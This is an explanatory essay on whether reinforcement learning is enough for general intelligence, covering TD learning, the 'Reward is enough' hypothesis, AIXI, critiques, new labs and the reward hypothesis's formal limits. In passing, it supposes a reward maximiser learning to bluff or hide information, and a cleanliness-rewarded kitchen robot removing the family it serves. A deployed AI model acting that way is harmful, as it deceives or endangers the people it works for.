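# Whether reinforcement learning is a sufficient basis for general intelligence and self-improvement

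## Reinforcement learning and the different claims made for it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning which actions to take by trying them and receiving a numerical reward. It is one of the main branches of machine learning, alongside learning from labelled examples and finding structure in unlabelled data. Programs that learn this way play chess and Go better than any person, and developers use RL to train large language models in mathematics and programming. Some of the researchers who built the field think that RL in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Critics think RL explains a small part of what brains and capable AI systems do, and that other kinds of learning explain most of it. Part of this disagreement is about words, because people use "reinforcement learning"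 in three senses and make at least four separate claims when they call it sufficient.

### The loop of action and reward

In the standard formulation, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and faces a new state. In his handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto, who helped found the field, allows this number to be any evaluation of the agent's behaviour, whether a signal on success, a signal on failure, or a running measure such as the energy a robot is using. When Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, the reward was 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021).

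The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. The aim is to find a policy that earns a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

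A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation. Reward and value can differ sharply. For example, a Go position in which one side cannot lose has brought that side no reward yet, but its value is close to 1. Most RL methods choose actions by value, because acting for immediate reward can prevent the agent from getting larger rewards later.

### Learning from prediction errors

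The agent has to learn these values from experience, and the usual way is to compare what it expected with what then happened. The difference between the return just indicated by events and the return expected is the reward prediction error. Its step-by-step form is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

TD error = reward + γ × next value − current value

After each step the agent shifts its current estimate by a fraction of this error. That fraction is the learning rate.

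In a hypothetical experiment, a light comes on, one unit of juice follows, and the trial ends, so the next value is 0. The light's value starts at 0, γ is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The experimenter gives the juice on the first three trials and withholds it on the fourth.

| Trial | Light's value before | Juice | TD error | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
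| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The juice is the same on each of the first three trials, but the error halves each time because the light predicts more of it. On the fourth trial, no juice comes when it is due, and the error is large and negative. The error therefore measures how far the reward differs from the prediction, not how large the reward is. Some dopamine cells in the brain fire in a similar pattern, which is a large part of why neuroscientists became interested in RL.

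The same rule can carry value backwards in time. Suppose that after trial 3 a tone, new to the learner, sounds just before the light. No juice arrives when the light comes on, so the reward at that step is 0, but the light already has a value of 0.875. The TD error for the tone is 0 + 0.875 − 0, and the tone's value rises to 0.4375 before any juice arrives on that trial. Learning one estimate from another in this way partly solves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. The problem is severe in a game like Go, where hundreds of moves may precede a single reward of +1.

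So far the learner has only predicted. It can also learn how to act by using the same error to adjust its policy. If an action leads to a better situation than expected, the learner becomes more likely to repeat it in the same state. Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used this kind of method in 1983 to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Another method, Q-learning, stores a value for each action in each state and normally picks the action with the highest value. Barto notes that it converges on the correct values if the learning rate shrinks appropriately and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. No practical system comes near that second condition in a large environment, so the guarantee has limited practical value.

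Exploration matters in reinforcement learning because a reward evaluates the action the agent took but does not indicate which action would have been best. An agent that always picks the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse. Supervised learning avoids this problem because each example comes with the right answer.

### Models of the world, and learning without reward

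Model-free RL learns values or policies directly from experience. Model-based RL also learns how the world behaves, and plans by predicting what different actions would lead to before taking any of them. A model-free learner may need to fall into a hole several times before its estimates change enough to keep it away, while a model-based learner can avoid the hole the first time if it can predict the fall and rate it as bad.

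The model itself can be learned without any reward. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. Language models are pretrained this way, by learning to predict each next word in a vast amount of text. Developers call this stage pretraining because further training follows it. They may then train the model to imitate good answers, or apply RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and the result is the reward.

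Video can serve the same purpose as text. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict compressed descriptions of hidden parts of each clip. They then trained a second component on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories, although the team had collected no data from those robots and gave the system no reward for the task. The tasks were modest, but they show that prediction combined with planning can provide a useful part of competence.

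### Three meanings of "reinforcement learning"

Whether the robot system just described uses RL depends on which of three things the speaker means.

RL can refer to a problem in which an agent must act in an environment so as to maximise its return. The agent may use any method, such as learning by trial and error, calculating the answer from a known model, or consulting a book. On this reading, almost any goal-directed system counts as RL, provided that someone can write down a number that rises as the goal comes closer. The essay *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* extends the reading by counting internal steps, such as updating a representation, as "actions". It also cites a remark by Barto that any supervised task can be converted into an RL task. For example, one could convert picture labelling by giving a reward of 1 for each correct label. The result is an RL task, although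 the conversion loses information, since the learner finds out that "cat" was wrong but not that "fox" was right.

RL can also mean a family of algorithms, those that estimate values from TD errors or adjust a policy according to the rewards it earns. Which methods belong to this family is disputed, and a pretrained model with a planner is a borderline case. One example is the system in Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), *LeWorldModel*. It learns from recordings of images and actions, without rewards, to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to predict the next list from the current one and an action. To reach a goal, it compresses an image of the goal and tries random action sequences in its model. It scores each sequence by how far the predicted end point is from the goal, then samples new sequences near the best ones. After several rounds, it carries out the first few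 actions and plans again. It has no learned policy or value function, and it does no trial and error in the outside world. Maes and colleagues compare it with two RL algorithms, which suggests that they see it as something else. Yet Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, covers planning at the moment of decision in the chapter on model-based RL. On the first reading, the system clearly counts as RL, because the negative of the distance to the goal is a reward.

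The oldest meaning comes from psychology. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he set out in the early twentieth century, holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that was followed by a satisfying outcome. Psychologists call this strengthening "reinforcement". The law does not require the animal to maximise a discounted sum or compute a TD error. A rat obeys it by pressing a lever more often after doing so has brought food, whatever its brain is calculating. The planner of Maes and colleagues does not obey the law, because its model stays fixed while it plans, and the success of a plan today does not make the planner more likely to choose it tomorrow.

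The difference between these meanings matters because someone can defend RL in the broad sense and then draw conclusions about RL in the narrow sense. If every system that achieves goals is doing RL by definition, then RL is trivially sufficient for intelligence, but that gives an engineer no reason to prefer one training method over another.

### Four claims of sufficiency

The claims that people make under the heading "RL is enough" are these:

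1. One can write every goal as a reward.
2. Maximising reward in a rich world would produce general intelligence.
3. Brains work this way.
4. RL is a practical way to build general AI.

Sutton proposed the first claim, known as the reward hypothesis. It concerns what rewards can express, not how to maximise them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving RL would be sufficient to build AI. The inference is sound, but "solving RL" here means succeeding at the problem in its full generality, and the argument does not establish how long any known algorithm would take to do that. Bowling and colleagues add in a footnote that RL may also be necessary, since any system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise reward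 at least implicitly. This defines RL so broadly that no capable system could be a counterexample to the claim.

Silver and colleagues make the claim about general intelligence, and they separate it from the reward hypothesis and from their further conjecture that trial-and-error learners will achieve general intelligence in practice. The claim about brains usually rests on the law of effect or on the resemblance between dopamine and TD errors, so it mixes the psychological and algorithmic meanings of reinforcement learning. Only the practical claim is strictly about algorithms, and it is the one a company would spend money on.

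Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct proof of a hard theorem and 0 for anything else expresses the goal perfectly, which is consistent with the reward hypothesis. But a program that starts by typing random symbols will in practice never earn the 1, so it will learn nothing from the reward. The same reward may work well for a language model that already writes plausible proofs.

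Even if the reward hypothesis is false because some human goals do not reduce to a single number, an agent might still need to become generally intelligent to achieve a simpler goal that does, such as keeping its battery charged for decades in a changing world.

Natural selection illustrates how maximising a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence without being a practical way to build it. If reproductive success counts as a reward, as Silver and colleagues are willing to accept, then maximising a reward has already produced general intelligence once. But that took billions of years, which is too long for an engineering project. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an RL agent would need.

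The claim about brains is the least closely connected to the others. A brain could run TD learning on top of inborn circuitry that no engineer knows how to reproduce. The claim would then be true, but RL would still not be enough to build a brain. It is equally possible that brains do something quite different and that RL works well in computers anyway.

The practical claim is hard to judge because nobody builds leading systems with RL alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the current recipe as pretraining on human-made data followed by several stages of tuning, some of which use RL. According to the report, the later stages, often built from synthetic RL tasks and curated data, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. If such a system became generally intelligent, supporters could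 credit the RL while critics credited the human-made data, and only evidence about what each stage contributes could settle the disagreement.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves the methods that produce AI, and the improved AI then does the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, suggesting that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines. The feedback can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a stricter condition from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the change must increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at a task. AlphaZero is a borderline case. Stronger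 play gave it better games to learn from, which Genewein and colleagues treat as improvement through data, but it never got better at designing learning programs.

Whether RL is sufficient could affect how fast self-improvement runs and what it needs. If RL is a practical way to build general AI, a laboratory mainly needs tasks that a computer can score and enough computing power to run the attempts. Some AI research already comes with a score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Models could practise on tasks like this and then apply the skill to building their successors, with computing power as the main limit. If RL mostly sharpens abilities that come from elsewhere, the gains from such practice would level off, and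 progress would depend on something else, perhaps new data or human judgement about which problems to pursue. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgement. Genewein and colleagues think improvement could also stall if reliable ways to evaluate the work do not develop as quickly as the systems that produce it.

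## The claim that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence

Intelligent animals can see, remember, plan, communicate and deceive. AI researchers have usually given each ability its own training goal, such as labelling objects for vision or parsing sentences for language. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind propose that the single goal of maximising reward could account for all of these abilities.

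"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To do well, it must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places, and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty plates under glare and clutter, and might need enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess. The most extreme example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs to find beaches and pick things up. To collect far more pebbles, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, invent quarrying machines or run a company.

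The claim is stronger than saying that one can train almost any behaviour by rewarding it. Silver and colleagues think that even a reward for collecting pebbles, which isn't designed to teach language or engineering, would lead to those abilities because the world is complicated enough to make them useful. They therefore expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. They also conjecture that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its return must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires.

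Much depends on whether the agent can learn to maximise its reward. Collecting as many pebbles as possible may require a company, but an agent can collect a respectable number with only a bucket. Once it is good at using the bucket, it would have to spend a long time collecting fewer pebbles while it learned to talk, negotiate and hire. It may not learn these skills unless something rewards the steps in between or makes the agent explore them for other reasons.

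### How one reward might produce particular abilities

Silver and colleagues treat perception as part of acting. A standard image classifier learns to make as few errors as possible, but for an animal, the harm an error causes depends on what the animal is doing. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker. Turning to check for a predator also takes time and energy. An agent that maximises reward would take both the harm from errors and the effort of looking into account, without a separate theory of vision.

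"Reward is enough" accepts that predicting text had already solved many language problems that researchers used to tackle separately, but argues that prediction misses purpose. A salesperson chooses words to make a sale, and people facing a new disease need to say things that no existing text contains. Today's language models combine prediction with reward. Their success fits the view that reward adds something to prediction, but it does not show that reward could have produced language by itself.

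Researchers often describe social intelligence as finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random. A reward maximiser can do better than this by playing paper more often against an opponent who plays rock too often. It would also learn to bluff or hide information when that increases its reward.

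On this view, an agent needs to generalise because it lives a long life in one varied world. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and may have to cope with an injury or a drought, without being told that a new task has begun. The view also treats imitation more broadly than standard imitation learning does, which copies a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has no record of her muscle commands, so it must work out how her movements correspond to its own. It can also learn from her mistakes.

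These examples show why reward could make each ability worth having, but not that a learner would acquire all of them. Course slides from McGill University aptly call the paper a thought experiment. Silver and colleagues cite working systems that learned board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, but admit that these systems faced far narrower environments than nature.

"Reward is enough" offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and it leaves open how to build the agent. It says that one can construct environments in which learning fails, and that the rate of progress will depend on the algorithm and its inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others. It also acknowledges that some knowledge has to come before any experience. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions, so evolution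 must supply that knowledge, as a designer might for a machine.

### An ideal maximiser that nobody can build

A mathematical definition of intelligence seems at first to support the claim. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the intelligence of an agent as the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

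intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other would score about 0.116, while an agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in both would score about 0.078. The specialist scores higher because the simpler environment has four times the weight. The real definition sums over infinitely many environments, so a high score requires competence in a great many of them. The weights also depend on the programming language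 used to measure K.

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never finish running and no general procedure can find all the ones that fit the observations. A restricted version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps. It is computable, but the computation needed for each action grows roughly as t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls such agents physically infeasible.

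AIXI therefore shows that a perfect reward maximiser would be extremely intelligent, which follows almost directly from defining intelligence as expected reward. It does not show that a learner with limited memory and time would move towards that ideal. The best policy such a learner can find may be a narrow trick that works in the situations it usually meets. Silver and colleagues recognise this difference, setting aside universal frameworks as incomputable and describing an agent with limited capacity in a world that keeps changing while it decides. A lion, for example, may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. This makes their claim more relevant to engineering, but they cannot use AIXI's optimality as evidence for it.

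### Whether the claim is circular, and where behaviour comes from

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objects that the argument is too vague to mean much. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving goals, then reward maximisation doesn't explain intelligence. He compares the argument to that of the doctor in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

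The best reply to Roitblat is that the claim makes testable predictions once the reward and the environment are specified. The definition of intelligence does not imply that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will learn to talk if it lives among people, but the hypothesis predicts it. If the most successful pebble collectors never communicated with anyone, the prediction would be wrong. However, a defender could always answer that the environment was too simple or the agent not capable enough, and Silver and colleagues give no threshold for either. Roitblat's complaint is therefore fair against the general hypothesis, but weaker against any specific prediction drawn from it.

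Roitblat's other objection is that reward can make an existing action more likely but cannot create the action. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. He credits much of AlphaZero's success to its designers, who supplied the rules of the game, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through moves.

Silver and colleagues have a partial answer, since they allow for built-in knowledge. A designer can also supply simple actions without supplying the behaviours made from them. AlphaZero was given the legal moves of Go, but its designers did not list which of the more than 16 billion ways to place the first four stones were good. Reward can select among combinations that no person has thought of. The mouse still cannot learn to fly, because no combination of its movements produces flight, but that limit applies under any theory of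 learning. The remaining difficulty is exploration, since an agent may never try a useful combination.

### Behaviourism, economics and invention

In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan, makes several arguments against the claim. The first is that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a person has to tell the robot in advance what not to do, which brings in human intelligence from outside.

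This is a serious objection to building the robot, but not to the claim about ability. A robot that could remove a whole family against their will would need considerable perception and planning. The example shows that a reward can produce competence without producing the behaviour its designer wanted. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) develops a different worry, that a single number cannot properly handle conflicting objectives.

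Glukhov also sees the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimuli, responses and reinforcement. B. F. Skinner, its best-known advocate, applied this explanation to language and culture as well as trained animals, and many psychologists came to think he had ignored too much of what happens inside the mind. Silver and colleagues answer that an RL agent can build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists did not deny internal states but treated them as secondary.

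The hypothesis resembles Skinner's behaviourism, which failed, but the resemblance does not refute it. RL researchers specify what an agent's internal states compute, such as a value function or a model of the world, and can test whether the agent works without them. These internal states also weaken an objection that Noam Chomsky made to Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner's theory seems to require a past reward for saying that word about that kind of painting. An RL agent with a model and a value function can choose words it has never been rewarded for, because it can predict their effects. Behaviourism's failure is still a reason for caution, since it shows how easily one can invent a reward to explain any behaviour after the fact.

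The economic version of the objection is that people do not behave like *Homo economicus*, the imagined person who always maximises personal gain. Glukhov says that typical innovators gain little from their work, and that many criminals would earn more over their lives by obeying the law. Most people also start a company or choose a career too few times to learn the expected reward by trial and error. One reply is that the reward could include status, curiosity or a feeling of purpose as well as money, and that people may pursue it badly. But if any choice counts as maximising some hidden reward, no human behaviour could disprove the theory. A better defence is that an artificial agent could become intelligent by maximising a reward its designers have specified, even if reward does not explain everything people do.

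Glukhov's most interesting example is an organism that sends each signal N times to guard against errors. More copies reduce errors but use more energy, so some value of N is best, and trial and error could find it. Engineers use a cleverer method called a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can detect and repair damage. Adjusting N never turns repetition into a block code, so Glukhov concludes that an agent trained on a single reward could not invent one.

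The conclusion does not follow, because the agent in the example can change only one number. An agent that can write programs could write block codes, and a reward for efficient, accurate transmission would favour them. The example does show that much depends on the agent's options and how it searches them.

### From reward to experience

Silver and Sutton have since moved from the abstract hypothesis to a research programme. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI trained mainly on human data is running out of useful material, and that this data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. They want agents to generate most of their own data by acting over months or years, rather than in short conversations. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of those actions. For example, someone would eat a cake and report how it tasted, instead of an expert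 judging whether the recipe looks good.

They still think that maximising one such signal very effectively might be enough for broad intelligence, but they concede that a single fixed reward would make a poor general assistant. They propose a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination over time according to the user's satisfaction, so that a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of independent learning.

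Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had created over many years, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. This is good evidence that an agent can generate far more experience than the human data it starts with. It is weaker evidence that reward is enough, because AlphaProof started from human proofs and few real-world tasks can be checked as reliably as a formal proof. Silver and Sutton also say that the success of earlier RL agents, which were trained in simulators, never extended to open-ended problems with unclear rewards.

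Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, Kahn reported in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The London company is a direct bet on the strong form of the claim. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. *The Superlearner* (2026), an announcement by another investor, Index Ventures, attributes this approach to a belief that human knowledge is the ceiling on intelligence. According to FutureSearch, the company raised $1.1 billion before it had a product. Fortune (2026) reported in September that six "cofounders" had joined, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft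 II. Experienced researchers and investors therefore take the idea seriously, but Ineffable appears to have published no technical results yet.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton has started a company too, Oak Lab, which he founded in Toronto in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They explained their thinking in a podcast interview, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot fully model each other. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves.

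The hypothesis extends a point in *Reward is enough*, where Silver and colleagues note that an early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa and could not have the knowledge needed for every possible life. It also explains why an idealised agent like AIXI is a poor guide to real agents, which are always much smaller than their worlds.

Sutton calls the use of synthetic data (training data generated by a program) "a big mistake". Javed objects that people must decide which synthetic data is worth having. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, engineers would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it, which they would not need to do if the drone learned from its own flights. Sutton adds that any simulator describes a tiny world and gets it wrong, leaving out things like the wear in a particular robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

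The interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation, which is a good counterexample. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that an agent should learn and correct its own. This is a reason to prefer experience where simulation is difficult, but synthetic data is still useful in mathematics, where the rules are known exactly and a proof that a program generates and checks is as valid as one from a person. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof's generated proofs as experience, so the dispute is partly about whether the learner or an engineer chooses what to generate.

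The big world hypothesis also supports continual learning more directly than it supports reward. A system that never received a reward but kept learning by predicting what it sees would satisfy much of the argument. Sutton and Javed also do not reject prior knowledge. Javed told Sequoia that any amount of pretraining is fine and that the real disagreement is over models that stop learning once people start using them. Oak Lab differs in this from Ineffable, which plans to do without pretraining.

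Sutton calls language models a scientific breakthrough, but puts fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He did not measure this, and the figure depends on how one divides up intelligence. He and Javed think the missing parts include continual learning and the ability to form new abstractions, learn a model of the world in terms of them, and plan with it. Sutton also said that nobody in the field has learned a model and then planned with it, which is too strong because the robot system of Assran and colleagues did so. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered itself. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* also reports Sutton's view that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. But a proof checker or a test can provide that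 evaluation, so this limit does not apply to systems that combine a language model with one.

Oak Lab has published some technical work on a much smaller problem than general intelligence. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, its first research post compares a new algorithm, NetworkIDBD, with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The standard method adjusts weights across the whole network in response to each error, so it partly learns from noise. NetworkIDBD learns to assign credit only to signals that help prediction, and in the lab's tests it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. An earlier algorithm from Sutton's group, continual backprop, addresses the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn. It keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which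 are useful.

These methods could help any neural network that has to learn from a continuous stream of data, whether or not it uses rewards. They are also parts of a larger design, which the abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes as a model-based RL agent that would invent features of its world, set itself subtasks based on them, learn to carry out those subtasks, and plan with the results. Sutton told Sequoia that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" of how to complete all the steps. In 2025 he and Silver had written that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. When he founded Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. He still expects intelligence to come from experience and reward, but he now thinks the algorithms this requires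 are largely missing.

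## Whether one reward number can express every goal

Silver and colleagues start from a reward that somebody has already chosen, such as cleanliness or pebbles. Whether a suitable reward exists for every goal is a separate question, which mathematicians can answer fairly precisely. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can usefully be described as maximising the expected value of one total, which is the sum of the scalar rewards an agent receives over time. A scalar is a single number, and an expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one counts as a goal.

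### The conditions a goal must meet

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. One policy counts as better than another if, from some point in time onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always the preferred ones. Bowling and colleagues prove that a matching reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

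1. Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. One can like an apple and a banana equally, but one cannot have no view.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
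4. Continuity: if an apple is best and chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as a banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The factor depends on that experience, not on the futures.

The condition about time can be illustrated with someone who would rather go to the beach than to a museum and must take a train to either. Under this condition, the train ride may weaken the preference, since both outings now come later, but it cannot reverse it. The ride must also weaken the preference between any other two outings by the same factor, which is the discount factor γ.

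The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history has a utility, a number such that the better gamble always has the higher average. This already provides a reward of a kind, because a designer could pay the agent the change in utility at each step. But that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far, so working it out may require a complete memory. The fifth condition removes the dependence. If u is the utility, e is an experience and h is the history that follows it, then

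u(e followed by h) = r(e) + γ(e) × u(h)

This has the same form as a return, with a reward r that depends only on the latest experience, called a Markov reward. The converse also holds, so anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five conditions, knowingly or not. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building the reward from the preferences and a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

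A sensible goal can break independence. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that it expects no more than one accident a year. It has three policies, with these hypothetical yearly results:

| Policy | Deliveries (thousands) | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1.5 |
| Careful | 60 | 0.5 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers careful to fast, because fast breaks the limit. If a coin flip decides each year whether the drivers follow the chosen policy or stay parked, fast averages 50,000 deliveries and 0.75 accidents. That is within the limit, so the company now prefers fast to careful, which averages only 30,000 deliveries. Mixing each policy with the same third option has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind, which also breaks continuity.

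A defender of the hypothesis could say that the company should penalize each accident instead. If each accident cancels out 50,000 deliveries, careful scores 35 and fast scores 25, and the coin flip halves both scores without changing their order. That goal is coherent, but it isn't the one the company stated, and many real safety rules are limits rather than penalties.

### A task that needs memory

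The best-known counterexample, from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), involves time rather than chance. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its task is to press the same button in both rooms, so "always left" and "always right" are acceptable policies and the other two are not.

Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. They then share one value function, because each room has only one highest achievable value. Since "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, left and right are both best actions in every room. Any policy that takes a best action in every room is optimal, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well.

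It does not help to let one acceptable policy earn more than the other. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d the rewards for left and right in the second. For one visit to each room, without discounting, the returns are:

| Buttons pressed | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, right | No | a + d |
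| Right, left | No | b + c |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The published example instead requires a different button in each room, and the same problem arises for an agent told to keep moving in one direction on a grid. These tasks break the condition about time, which does not allow an earlier experience to reverse a later preference. In both room examples, the button pressed in the first room determines which button is better in the second.

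Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give a fast algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. A designer who is unsure which of two environments the agent will face may find that no single reward works in both, even if a different reward would work in each.

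Adding memory to the state solves the two-room problem. If the state records which button the agent pressed in the first room, "second room after left" and "second room after right" become different states. A reward of 1 for a matching press in the second room now gives both acceptable policies a return of 1 and the others a return of 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar procedure to build states. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that determines what to add to the state when rewards are written as logical statements about the past.

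Adding memory to the state makes the problem larger to learn. The two-room task grows only from two states to three, but a task that depended on a full record of 20 left-or-right choices could need 2^20 (more than a million) versions of its final state. Unless the agent can generalise across these versions, it must learn about each one separately. Somebody also has to work out what is worth remembering. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests that designers could use a failed search for a reward as a sign that something may be missing from the state.

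Caution about risk can also require memory. Many people would take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express this kind of caution about the total. A designer could instead reward the square root of the total, which is 2.24 for the certain option and averages 1.66 for the gamble. But then the first point adds 1 to the reward and the tenth adds only 0.16, so the state has to include a running total.

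Memory is not always enough. Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. A designer who knew the environment thoroughly could penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. But the designer would then be solving part of the problem for the agent, and the penalties could be wrong in a different environment.

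### Several rewards instead of one

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent should receive a separate reward for each thing that matters. They point out that animals have conflicting needs that work on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain at once, but it can go hours or days without eating. Food also becomes more valuable as the animal gets hungrier, and water as it gets thirstier, so there is no fixed exchange rate between them.

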